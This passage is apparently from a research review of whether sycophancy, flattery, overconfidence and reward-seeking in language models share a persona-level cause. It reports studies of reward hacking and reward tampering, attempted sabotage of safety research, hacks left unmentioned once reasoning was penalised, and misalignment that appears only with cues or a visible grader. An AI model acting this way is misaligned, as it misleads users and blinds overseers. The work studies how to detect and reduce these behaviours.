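One of their recipes adds flexibility and liveliness and subtracts fairness, which should produce enthusiastic flattery. Another adds forgiveness and fearfulness and subtracts creativity, which should produce timid compliance.

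There is little evidence so far that the behaviours share one internal direction. In four small models, the sycophancy direction was most similar to extraversion and had little or no similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It was also similar to honesty-humility, which is odd, because people who score low on that trait flatter others to get what they want. The researchers had not yet tested whether adding the proposed traits together makes a model sycophantic.

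They developed the idea in a later study of Gemma 2 9B. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three modes of sycophancy, each with its own recipe:

| Mode | Why the character agrees | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | To keep the peace | Flexibility, gentleness, dependence, low prudence |
| Ingratiating | To win approval, often with flattery | Flexibility, liveliness, low sincerity |
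| Conflict-avoidant | To escape the risks of disagreeing | Flexibility, anxiety, low prudence |

The model responded to 948 situations involving social pressure, such as flattery or group agreement. For each situation, it was told to play one of these characters or a neutral one. The researchers subtracted the neutral activations to isolate the character's effect.

The replies were hard to tell apart. A language model that read only the text picked the right condition out of five 57.8% of the time. The activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, which is unsurprising because each mode had its own instructions. When the researchers removed the instructions and used only situations designed to bring out each mode, a classifier was still 96.7% accurate, though they acknowledge that it may have picked up on the wording of the situations.

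The main directions of the three modes were nearly parallel, and the modes differed in directions that accounted for less of the variation. They also used largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads the researchers disabled, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two, but none was specific to the ingratiating or conflict-avoidant mode. A character who flatters for approval and one who agrees out of anxiety therefore seem to share most of their internal mechanisms, at least in this one model.

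The recipes predict roughly this pattern. If the trait directions were all equal in length and at right angles to each other, the warm and conflict-avoidant modes would have a similarity of 2/√12, or 0.58, because they share two traits. The other pairs share only flexibility and would have similarities of about 0.3. Jain and colleagues found that the warm and conflict-avoidant modes were the most closely aligned pair, but they used the same lists of traits to define the characters, so the agreement partly results from those definitions.

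These results are consistent with the low similarity between praise and agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues isolated a single feature of a reply, while this study compared whole characters, all of whom give in to the user.

The common part may also reflect a shared situation more than a shared cause. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) extracted one direction for moments when a model decides to cheat on a programming task and another for moments when it decides not to. The two directions had a similarity of 0.35, even though the decisions are opposite. The researchers suggest that the overlap mostly represents the model finishing its reasoning and being about to act. Characters who face the same social pressure could have overlapping directions for a similar reason.

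### When similarity is a poor guide

Researchers often infer that two traits are independent when their directions have low cosine similarity. Studies of other personality traits show that traits with low similarity can be dependent and that traits with high similarity can be independent.

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for ten traits, such as calm, dependable and careless. They describe the vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), but some pairs were far from it. Calm and dependable had a similarity of 0.75, and nervous and careless 0.60. The researchers attribute this to associations in the training text, which may often describe anxious people as inattentive.

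They then steered a model towards nervousness and scored its replies from 0 to 100 for both traits. At a strength of 2, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, so the increase in carelessness was 18% of the increase in nervousness. The similarity between the two vectors would have suggested a much larger side effect. If they are equally long, adding the nervous vector at strength 2 includes adding about 1.2 times the careless vector, which raised carelessness by 81 points when used alone at strength 1.

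Even the 18% may not all come from the overlap between the vectors. The judge may have mistaken some nervous replies for careless ones, or the model may have become more careless after writing nervous words. The second would be a small case of mutual reinforcement.

Directions with low similarity can also have similar effects. Kelkar and colleagues compared critical characters' vectors with a purpose-built sycophancy vector. On Gemma 2 27B, the critical characters' vectors were either at right angles to the sycophancy vector or pointed slightly towards more sycophancy, so the small overlap cannot explain why steering towards these characters reduced sycophancy. The Judge and Peacekeeper vectors had a similarity of 0.65, yet steering towards Judge reduced the rate of sycophantic answers by 9.3 points, while steering towards Peacekeeper had no reliable effect.

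These results make sense because a vector's effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use the activations. If a later layer adds two activations together, raising either one has the same effect, even though the two changes are at right angles. If later layers ignore a direction, two vectors can overlap heavily along it without sharing any effect on behaviour. Steering is therefore a better test of independence than cosine similarity.

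### Overconfidence and reward-seeking

No published study appears to compare the direction for sycophancy with one for overconfidence or reward-seeking, so the evidence on directions covers only half of the behaviours in the shared-cause explanation.

The nearest comparison is a study of reward models, which score replies during training. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers to legal and policy questions, one sound and one with a particular flaw. One category of flaws included excessive agreement with the user and "hedge stripping", the removal of appropriate caveats, which is close to overconfidence. They took the flaws for which a reward model most often scored the flawed answer higher, and calculated a direction for each from those pairs. They expected these directions to overlap and treated them as spanning several dimensions, not as a single direction for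 all reward hacking.

The scores also suggest that a reward model can favour confidence without favouring agreement. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time when the flawed answer lacked caveats. For the other two flaws in the same category, it scored the sound answer higher 74% and 99% of the time. Training on this reward model's scores might therefore make a language model more overconfident without making it agree more. But the way a reward model represents flawed answers may not match the way a language model produces them.

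Research on reward hacking in language models has mostly compared it with other concepts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses internal directions for taking shortcuts, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. Awareness of being evaluated is related to reward-seeking, but a model can detect that its work will be graded without tailoring the work to please the grader.

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming* compares sycophancy with writing needlessly long answers, another way of earning reward. It reports that copies of a Qwen-3 model trained to do one or the other had separate internal representations. However, the copy trained on flattering replies scored 0.407 for sycophancy, against 0.408 for the copy trained normally, so any difference between their activations had no measurable effect on sycophantic behaviour.

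To compare the four directions properly, researchers would have to extract them all from the same model in the same conversations. They would also have to separate overconfidence from confidence that the model's accuracy justifies, and reward-seeking from awareness of a grader.

### From directions to causes

Separate directions can have a common cause in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes sycophancy to reward models that associate agreement with quality. If the same reward model also favoured praise and certainty, training could strengthen three separate directions at once, even though steering one would not affect the others.

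A common cause can also act within a single reply. An eager-to-please persona could activate a flattery direction in the first sentence and an agreement direction in the second. Vennemeyer and colleagues might not have detected this, because they took activations from the end of replies to which they had added praise themselves. Varying praise and agreement separately is the right way to test whether a model represents them separately, but it also removes their tendency to occur together, which the two explanations are meant to explain.

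The opposite mistake is to treat a shared direction as proof of a shared cause. Suppose flattery adds f to the activations and agreement adds s, where f and s have the same length and are at right angles. Suppose also that praise early in a reply makes agreement more likely, so that 80% of flattering replies agree with the user and only 20% of the others do. If half of all replies flatter, the differences of means are:

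- flattery: f + 0.6s
- agreement: s + 0.6f

Their cosine similarity is 1.2/1.36, or 0.88. This example has no persona, and the directions overlap only because one behaviour leads to the other. Someone who extracted these directions from ordinary replies would still probably conclude that the model has one direction for both behaviours.

The evidence counts against the simplest shared-cause explanation, in which a single direction produces both flattery and agreement. A persona earlier in the causal chain could still produce both, or the two behaviours could reinforce each other.

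### Tracing influence between features

Causal tracing could help to separate these possibilities. Researchers change one feature at a particular layer and word, then measure how other features respond at later layers and words. For the houseplant conversation, they could proceed in four steps:

1. Find features for the persona, flattery and agreement, using conversations in which the three vary separately.
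2. Raise the persona feature while the model reads the user's message, and measure the change in flattery and agreement.
3. Repeat this while holding the flattery feature and the words of the compliment fixed.
4. Raise the flattery feature alone, and measure agreement later in the reply.

Suppose the second step raises the log odds of endorsing the plan by 1.0 and the third raises them by 0.7. If the effects add up, 0.3 of the persona's influence passes through flattery and 0.7 does not. If a shared cause were the whole explanation, the second and third steps would raise the log odds equally, and the fourth would have no effect on agreement. If the behaviours only reinforced each other, the fourth step would increase agreement, and there would be no persona feature to raise.

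Continuing from the steered compliment without steering would then separate influence through the words from influence through the activations.

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) provides some evidence about when sycophancy develops in models that write out their reasoning before answering. A classifier using activations at the end of the user's prompt predicted whether the answer would be sycophantic with only 55% to 68% accuracy, close to chance. It was 8 to 18 percentage points more accurate at key sentences in the reasoning. In one model, activations during the reasoning accounted for 74% of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards the user's suggestion.

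If the user's message activated a persona that determined the answer, the classifier should have done better at the start. The gradual build-up is consistent with both a loop within the reasoning and a persona that grows stronger as the model writes.

Meek and colleagues observed that activity along their reward-hacking direction was especially volatile shortly before a model cheated or wrote about cheating. If sycophancy also involves short spikes, averaging the activity over the whole reply would hide which behaviour came first.

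Failing to find a link would be hard to interpret, because models often have several routes to the same behaviour. When Jain and colleagues added the eight main directions of the ingratiating mode to a neutral run, they reproduced 98% of the mode's effect on behaviour. But removing a mode's main directions had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. Disabling some pairs of attention heads also did little more than disabling one, because each head compensated for the other. A researcher who blocked only one path from flattery to agreement might therefore see no change even if flattery causes agreement.

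## Does changing one behaviour change the others?

Several teams have trained models to be more sycophantic, to hack rewards or to behave better, and then tested them for behaviours the training had not targeted. If those behaviours also change, either a shared cause or mutual reinforcement could explain it. Training the houseplant model to endorse bad plans might make it flatter users more because the training strengthened an eager-to-please persona, or because praise fits a reply that endorses the plan. The two behaviours may also simply share some weights, so that changing one disturbs the other.

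Editing one behaviour in a transcript is a cleaner test than training because the weights stay the same. Nobody appears to have published that experiment for these four behaviours, so most of the evidence comes from training.

The relative sizes of the changes can help distinguish a shared cause from mutual reinforcement. If training acts only through a single cause, the behaviours should change in the same proportions whether the data contained bad business plans or hacked software tests. Under mutual reinforcement, the proportions can vary more, because some behaviours may affect each other more strongly than others do.

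### Sycophancy training and calibration

Sahoo used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers. A reply scored 1 for agreeing, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting, plus up to 0.5 for wording that expressed certainty. After 750 training steps, Sahoo tested the model's calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, using the probabilities it assigned to the options.

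| Version of Qwen3-8B | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The sycophantic model's error was 0.006 higher than the original's, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 38% of the time. The increase may not reflect greater confidence, because accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, and in a model that is overconfident throughout, that alone would raise the error by 0.007.

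The result is weak evidence that sycophancy and overconfidence are separate, because training may have barely made the model more sycophantic. If so, there was little reason for its calibration to change. The main results do not include how often the model agreed with wrong answers after training. Before training, it corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance limited the effect.

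The exam questions also did not include a user's opinion, so they test whether sycophancy training damages calibration in general, whereas the houseplant model is overconfident about a claim it has just endorsed. The training could have made the model's wording more confident without changing the probabilities that Sahoo measured.

### Sycophancy training and other misbehaviour

Two studies of sycophancy training reached very different results. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS and Qwen models on a public collection of sycophantic answers, which GPT-5-mini had expanded into full replies. They then tested the models on common misconceptions, forbidden requests, willingness to lie and open questions such as what they would do with power. Misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points.

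Domingues and colleagues found a much larger effect when they trained the eight EMERGE models on 10,099 sycophantic replies. The average shift across deception, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content and hostility to humans was 0.33, a third of the possible increase. The average excludes sycophancy because the researchers trained it directly. It also excludes hallucination and weapons-related help, because too few test questions remained after the researchers removed those on subjects that appeared in the training data.

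Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between the measures. A rise in deception from 60% to 65% is 5 percentage points but a shift of 0.125. This difference is large for deception because the EMERGE models already gave deceptive answers to 40% to 70% of the deception questions before fine-tuning. It is much smaller for the other four behaviours, which all started below 20%. Even if deception had reached its maximum shift of 1, the other four would still need an average shift of about 0.16 to produce the overall figure of 0.33.

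The choice of data probably matters more. When a dataset had several versions of differing severity, Domingues and colleagues used the most overt one because they wanted data likely to cause emergent misalignment. The persona account predicts that extreme sycophancy will have broader effects than mild agreement, because it is stronger evidence of a bad character. The two studies also used different models, and some models learn sycophancy much more readily than others. On 71 sycophancy questions about subjects absent from the training data, the shift was 0.83 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.22 for Llama-3.3-70B and zero for Qwen3.8-27B.

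Some of the apparent spread in EMERGE may also reflect sycophancy. The test for hostility to humans measures whether the model agrees with statements in favour of AI gaining power or escaping oversight. About 40% of the test for abusive content does the same with toxic statements about groups of people. The deception test pressures the model to deny a fact. A model that has learned to go along with the prompt could fail all three without becoming hostile, hateful or dishonest in other settings.

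However, copies trained on hallucinated answers shifted by 0.31 across the same five behaviours, even though their training did not target agreement. A tendency to agree with anything is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

If learning sycophancy caused the other changes, the models that learned the most sycophancy should also have changed the most in other behaviours. The published averages allow only a rough check, because they give each model's overall shift across all 13 datasets, not its shift after sycophancy training alone. Among the six models with more than a slight overall shift, the rank correlation between sycophancy learned and overall shift is about zero. For example, Llama-3.3-70B learned much less sycophancy than Gemma-3-12B but had a larger overall shift.

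### Recognising an evaluator

Sycophancy training did make Baek and colleagues' models better at distinguishing researchers from ordinary users. To measure this, the team first used invented documents to teach the models to include type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) in Python code during evaluations. The team then gave the models 100 programming requests, half in the technical style of AI researchers and half in ordinary language. A model scored well if it added type hints for the researcher-style requests and omitted them for the others.

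After sycophancy training, the scores rose significantly in GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen models, and less clearly in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.089). Perhaps a model that learns to fit its answers to users also learns to pay more attention to who is writing. This is close to reward-seeking but not the same, because a model can recognise an evaluator without trying to please one.

Baek and colleagues also steered GPT-OSS-20B without changing its weights. Steering with features related to sycophancy made the model more sensitive to evaluation cues, but features related to scheming, the hidden pursuit of the model's own goals, had a similar effect, so the effect may not be specific to sycophancy. One of the three groups of "sycophancy" features also concerned how a reply would be rated, which is closer to reward-seeking. Some of the apparent link between sycophancy and sensitivity to evaluation cues may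 therefore come from how the features were labelled.

### Training on reward hacking

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a curriculum that began with sycophancy and moved on to more serious ways of exploiting a reward. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens describe the result in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). The models tampered with their own rewards without being trained to, and standard safety training did not prevent it. The curriculum combined several kinds of exploit, so the models may have learned a general habit of exploiting rewards, and the result does not show that sycophancy alone leads to reward tampering.

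Two studies from 2025 began with reward hacking. In one of them, *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 1,000 examples of hacking harmless tasks and found that the models became misaligned outside those tasks. Domingues and colleagues include this dataset in their collection but did not use it in their main experiments, which required at least 4,000 examples, so there is no EMERGE profile showing, for example, whether reward hacking increases sycophancy more than it increases deception.

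Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning used for commercial models. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team first gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it in environments where the hacks worked. The model learned to exploit them, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

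A shared cause would explain why these behaviours appeared together, but the timing does not rule out mutual reinforcement, because one behaviour could influence another within a single reply. Inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behaviour during training, provides better evidence. It reduced the broader misalignment, as it did with insecure code. If hacking led directly to sabotage, permission to hack should make little difference as long as the model kept hacking. But permission should matter if the model draws conclusions about its character from the hacking.

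Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the studies by Denison and MacDiarmid used closed models and reported few training details. In their own 2026 study, they trained 11 open chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from simulated users. Half of these users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that pleased them but could harm them. In one example, a 23-year-old fashion model asks about taking up smoking to stay thin. The reply calls the idea smart and tells the user to go for it, so it contains both flattery and sycophantic agreement.

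The researchers trained the models in three settings. In Therapy Talk, the chatbot acted as a therapist and was told in its instructions which users were easily influenced. In Action Advice, a general chatbot had to infer this from how users wrote. In Political QA, the chatbot had to infer how firmly users held their political views. The researchers measured exploitation as the difference in harmful replies between gameable users and others. For Political QA, "harmful" meant matching the user's ideology.

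They then checked whether each model's score on an existing sycophancy benchmark predicted how much it exploited gameable users after training. Higher scores mean less sycophancy, so a negative correlation means that more sycophantic models exploited users more.

| Setting | Correlation with the sycophancy benchmark | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Action Advice | −0.87 | +0.81 |
| Political QA | −0.57 | +0.72 |
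| Therapy Talk | +0.31 | −0.84 |

With 11 models, a rank correlation is statistically significant only if its size is at least about 0.6. Sycophancy was therefore a reliable predictor only in Action Advice, though it came close in Political QA. A general eager-to-please persona should also have mattered in Therapy Talk, where encouraging a bad habit pleased the user.

Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is a good predictor when a model has to infer what the user wants, which fits Baek and colleagues' finding about writing style. Sycophancy and reward hacking may both use the skill of working out what an audience wants, without sharing a motive.

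Capability is a competing explanation. In Action Advice, exploitation had a correlation of 0.90 with capability, slightly stronger than its correlation with sycophancy, and larger models are often more sycophantic. The models with higher sycophancy scores may therefore have learned the exploit more easily because they were more capable. To separate the effects of sycophancy and capability, researchers could fine-tune copies of a single model to different levels of sycophancy before the reinforcement learning.

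The simulated ratings could also be a common cause outside the model. Among the models' replies, those with cautious phrases tended to earn lower rewards in all three settings, so the same training could encourage agreement and discourage caution.

### Training on beneficial traits

Good behaviour can also spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in 12 subject areas. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement-learning data. A baseline model had the same amount of training, all of it on ordinary data.

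The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, while three declined significantly. The gains depended on rewarding the traits. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. Rewarding the traits improved seven of those ten.

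In another experiment, all the added conversations concerned health. This model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. Its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

This is strong evidence that good behaviour spreads across subjects, but much weaker evidence that it spreads across behaviours. One of the 15 traits is pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules, which is almost the opposite of reward hacking. If training on the health conversations rewarded this trait, the improvement in programming could be the same behaviour in a new subject. Another trait is making assumptions and uncertainty visible, so a fall in overconfidence would not count as spread between behaviours either. The researchers would have to train each trait separately to test for that kind of spread.

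The model also refused more often, in 23.9% of replies on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases where neither model refused. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. But seven of these 20 tested the trained traits themselves, and their average gain was 0.199. The other 13 gained 0.061 on average, and very unevenly:

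| Evaluation | Gain when neither model refused |
|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacks on impossible programming tasks | +0.218 |
| Avoiding emotional reliance | +0.126 |
| Avoiding deceptive use of tools | +0.072 |
| General misalignment | +0.023 |
| Avoiding scheming | +0.002 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | −0.003 |

Some of the gains may depend on the model recognising a test. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The two groups differ in other ways, such as how much room they leave for improvement. Still, the model improved on 14 of the 16, so recognising artificial tests cannot explain all of the gains.

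The researchers also tested whether bad behaviour would still spread after this training. They fine-tuned two versions of the model on bad medical advice, one from before reinforcement learning and one trained on beneficial traits. In the earlier version, health scores fell by 0.33 on average, and scores on three broader alignment tests fell by 0.36. In the version trained on beneficial traits, health scores still fell by 0.26, but the broader scores fell by only 0.10.

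Bad medical advice and broader misalignment therefore do not have to increase in fixed proportion. The beneficial persona may have become harder to change, so the model learned the bad advice mainly as a narrow habit. However, the earlier version was not trained with reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

### The matrix of results

The table below shows how training on one behaviour affected others. It also includes two results from earlier sections, one for the copy of gpt-oss-120b that learned to reward-hack and became more reward-seeking, and one for the Qwen-3 copy trained on flattering replies.

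| Trained | Sycophancy | Flattery | Overconfidence | Reward-seeking or reward hacking | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Rose by 0.38 on average in EMERGE | Untested | No significant change | Reward tampering, but after a mixed curriculum | Rose by less than 5 points in one study, shifted by 0.33 in another |
| Flattery | No change, but the training may have failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
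| Overconfidence | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reward hacking | Untested | Untested | Untested | Reward-seeking rose | Rose |
| Beneficial traits together | No separate score | Untested | Trained directly | Reward hacking fell | Mostly fell |

Each of the four main behaviours could affect the other three, which gives twelve possible effects. Nine have not been tested, and tests of the other three gave no clear result. EMERGE could have provided related evidence by testing sycophancy-trained models for hallucination and hallucination-trained models for sycophancy, but only 28 and 16 suitable questions remained for these tests, and its minimum was 100.

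The matrix is also lopsided. Researchers have several times trained models to be sycophantic or to hack rewards, but they have then mostly tested them for lies, hatred and dangerous advice. Those tests are useful for detecting a villainous persona, but an eager-to-please persona would be more likely to show up as flattery and overconfidence, and those columns are nearly empty.

### Uniform or selective spread

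Changing one behaviour seems to change only some of the others, though overtly bad training data often has broad effects. In EMERGE, training on insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18, although the trained copies averaged 0.00 on the usual eight open-ended questions. After this training, ranking the models by change in discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by overall change, but ranking them by change in deception did not (a rank correlation of −0.19).

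The proportions also differ greatly between models. The table gives average shifts across the 13 datasets.

| Model | Deception | Dangerous content | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

Gemma-4-31B's deception shifted about two thirds as much as Ministral's, but its discrimination shifted only 2% as much. A single cause could produce this pattern only if the behaviours depended on it very differently in the two models. Companies might create that difference by training some behaviours to resist change, but a single cause would then be much less useful for predicting which behaviours spread.

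A change in the model's overall character would explain two other results more easily than a separate link between each pair of behaviours would. Training on sycophantic answers and training on hallucinated answers produced similar average shifts across the same five behaviours, although the two kinds of answer have little in common. Rewarding good conduct in conversations about health also reduced reward hacking in programming.

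A mixed explanation fits better, in which training data that implies a distinctly good or bad character changes many behaviours together, while milder data mostly changes behaviours that share a skill or a reward. Under this explanation, a model can learn ordinary sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's politics, without also becoming overconfident or reward-seeking.

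## Which interventions each explanation favours

A company whose chatbot flatters users and endorses their bad plans has to act before researchers settle why the two behaviours occur together. The company can change the model's activations, its training or the transcript it is given. The shared-cause and mutual-reinforcement explanations predict different results for most of these interventions.

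| Intervention | If a persona causes all the behaviours | If the behaviours reinforce one another |
|---|---|---|
| Steer against a persona direction | All the behaviours fall at once | Only behaviours that the direction happens to affect fall at first, and others may follow in later replies |
| Train against one behaviour | The others stay the same, unless the training also weakens the persona | The others fall too |
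| Train broad good conduct | Behaviours outside the training data improve as well | The trained behaviours improve, along with any that they sustain |
| Start a fresh conversation | Helps if the old conversation activated the persona, but not if the persona is the model's default | The behaviours stop until something triggers them again |
| Edit one behaviour out of the transcript | The others do not change | The others become less likely in later replies |
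| Remove user ratings from training | Helps if the ratings had strengthened the persona | Stops the growth from release to release, but not loops within a conversation |
| Act early instead of late | Makes little difference | Works better, because the behaviours have had less time to build up |

The two explanations differ most clearly on editing the transcript. Broad training, such as Jagadeesh and colleagues' training on beneficial traits, could help under either explanation, and so could removing user ratings. If these interventions worked, that would be weak evidence about the cause.

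A persona that the model infers afresh from each transcript combines the two explanations. Steering against the persona should work, and so should removing the text that leads the model to infer it.

### Suppressing one behaviour and leaving the cause

If the behaviours share a cause, suppressing one of them can leave the cause active. A company that penalises compliments might get a houseplant model that no longer tells the user they have a gift for business but still endorses the plan and gives it a 95% chance of success. Because the compliment was the easiest sign of the problem to notice, the company may believe it has fixed the model.

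*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar failure at Google, in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

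By a rough calculation, the penalty achieved little. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

The case shows what can happen when training suppresses a sign of a behaviour, but it is not evidence for a persona. Mentioning a shortcut does not cause the shortcut, so almost any explanation of reward hacking would predict this result. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage saying that Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read the model's reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative.

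### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

An intervention can also stop every behaviour from appearing in the usual tests without removing the cause. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked the fine-tuned models the usual eight open-ended questions, then asked again with a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

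| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat data | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good chat data | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Close to zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Close to zero | 7.1% |

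Mixing in good data therefore hid the misalignment much more than it removed it. Training on good data afterwards worked far better but did not remove it completely. The last row also qualifies the earlier finding that models do not become broadly misaligned when users have asked for the insecure code. GPT-4.1 did, but only when the question came with a note about preparing a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

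As a side effect, inoculation prompting also turned the wording of the training instruction into a trigger for the trained behaviour, whatever the instruction asked for. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting copies rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The side effect was weaker when the model had written its own training answers. In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training instruction 11.6% of the time when it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had.

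Loops within a conversation cannot explain these results, just as they cannot explain the original insecure-code experiments. A persona in the weights explains the results more easily, though it has to be one that certain cues switch on. Dubiński and colleagues call such patterns conditional personas.

A visible grader can also be a cue. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. It still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it complied with such requests when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was visible. After training a model to be less sycophantic, a company should therefore test it with ordinary questions, with messages like those in the original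 training data, and with a visible grader.

### Comparing text with activations

If a cause can stay active after its effects disappear from the text, checking the model's activations might reveal it. A student course project at Stanford University tried this on a small scale. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions in which the user always believed the wrong answer. The reward was:

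reward = C − J/100

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. J is a second language model's score, from 0 to 100, for how far the reply deferred to the user's belief.

On 200 new questions, J fell by 4.4 points in one run and 7.5 in another. The model's activations moved in the opposite direction, towards the persona vector for sycophancy, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A control run that rewarded only correct answers lowered J by 3.0 points and did not significantly change the activations.

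When the original model read the trained model's replies, its activations shifted about as much as the trained model's had (0.32 and 0.29). The shift therefore came from the wording of the replies, and training had hardly changed how the model processed them. The judge and the persona vector rated the same text differently. The result counts against the idea that a sycophantic persona persisted in the model while its text became less deferential.

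The student then added a penalty for activations along the persona vector. This time the activations moved away from sycophancy by more than a standard deviation, but J fell by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Moving the activations one standard deviation along the vector earned as much reward as lowering J from 100 to 0, so the training mostly changed the activations. The effects in the first experiment were small, and the project covers only one model and one trait. Even so, a company that wants to check its training with a persona vector would do well to keep that vector out of the reward.

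### The costs of steering

If the behaviours share a cause, the natural remedy is to steer against a persona. A developer can subtract the persona vector while the model writes, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The second method is called preventative steering. If the added vector already makes the model sycophantic during fine-tuning, training builds less sycophancy into the weights.

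In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured what else preventative steering changes. They fine-tuned three open models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers and tried steering vectors of increasing strength. Without steering, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they had been trained on. With the strongest steering, the sycophancy score fell to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B.

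Steering hardly changed the models' general knowledge or coherence, but it did change their willingness to help with harmful requests. After sycophancy steering, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59% of the unsafe requests in one benchmark, up from 42%. Its score on a second benchmark improved slightly, and its score on a third ended where it started. In Llama, the success rate of attacks on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance on another fell. A company that used only one of these benchmarks could conclude that steering had made the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which it chose.

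The hallucination vector had a much larger and mostly beneficial side effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of attacks fell from 72% to 4%, while the hallucination score only fell to 77%. The vector therefore affected refusals far more than hallucination. However, training on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened refusals, so the steering may mainly have prevented that damage. Each result comes from a single training run.

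Subtracting the vector while the model writes is simpler, but it also has side effects. Tang and colleagues found that it kept trait scores below 6% in models that had not been fine-tuned, usually without making replies incoherent. In Llama, though, strong steering against hallucination reduced coherence to 40%. They did not measure refusals for this method. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a sycophancy vector made attacks on Qwen2.5-7B more successful. A vector that only changed the length of replies did the same, so a vector need not represent a bad persona to have this effect. The paper proposes a cleaned version of each vector to reduce the problem, and these versions still had their intended effect. General role vectors, such as the Skeptic, can also reduce sycophancy, but Kelkar and colleagues found that some conditions degraded Qwen at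 high strengths.

### Correcting the source too late

If the behaviours sustain one another, a company can make the opposite mistake of removing whatever started them and expecting them to stop. Suppose flattery, agreement and overconfidence reinforce one another, so that a rise in one raises each of the other two by 0.45 times as much in the next reply. An excited message raises all three by 1. The increase in each is 0.9 after one reply and still 0.35 after ten. Calming the user down then would remove the trigger, but the behaviours would keep reinforcing one another. A single instruction to answer normally may also fail, as it partly did in Lee and colleagues' experiment when several symptoms were active.

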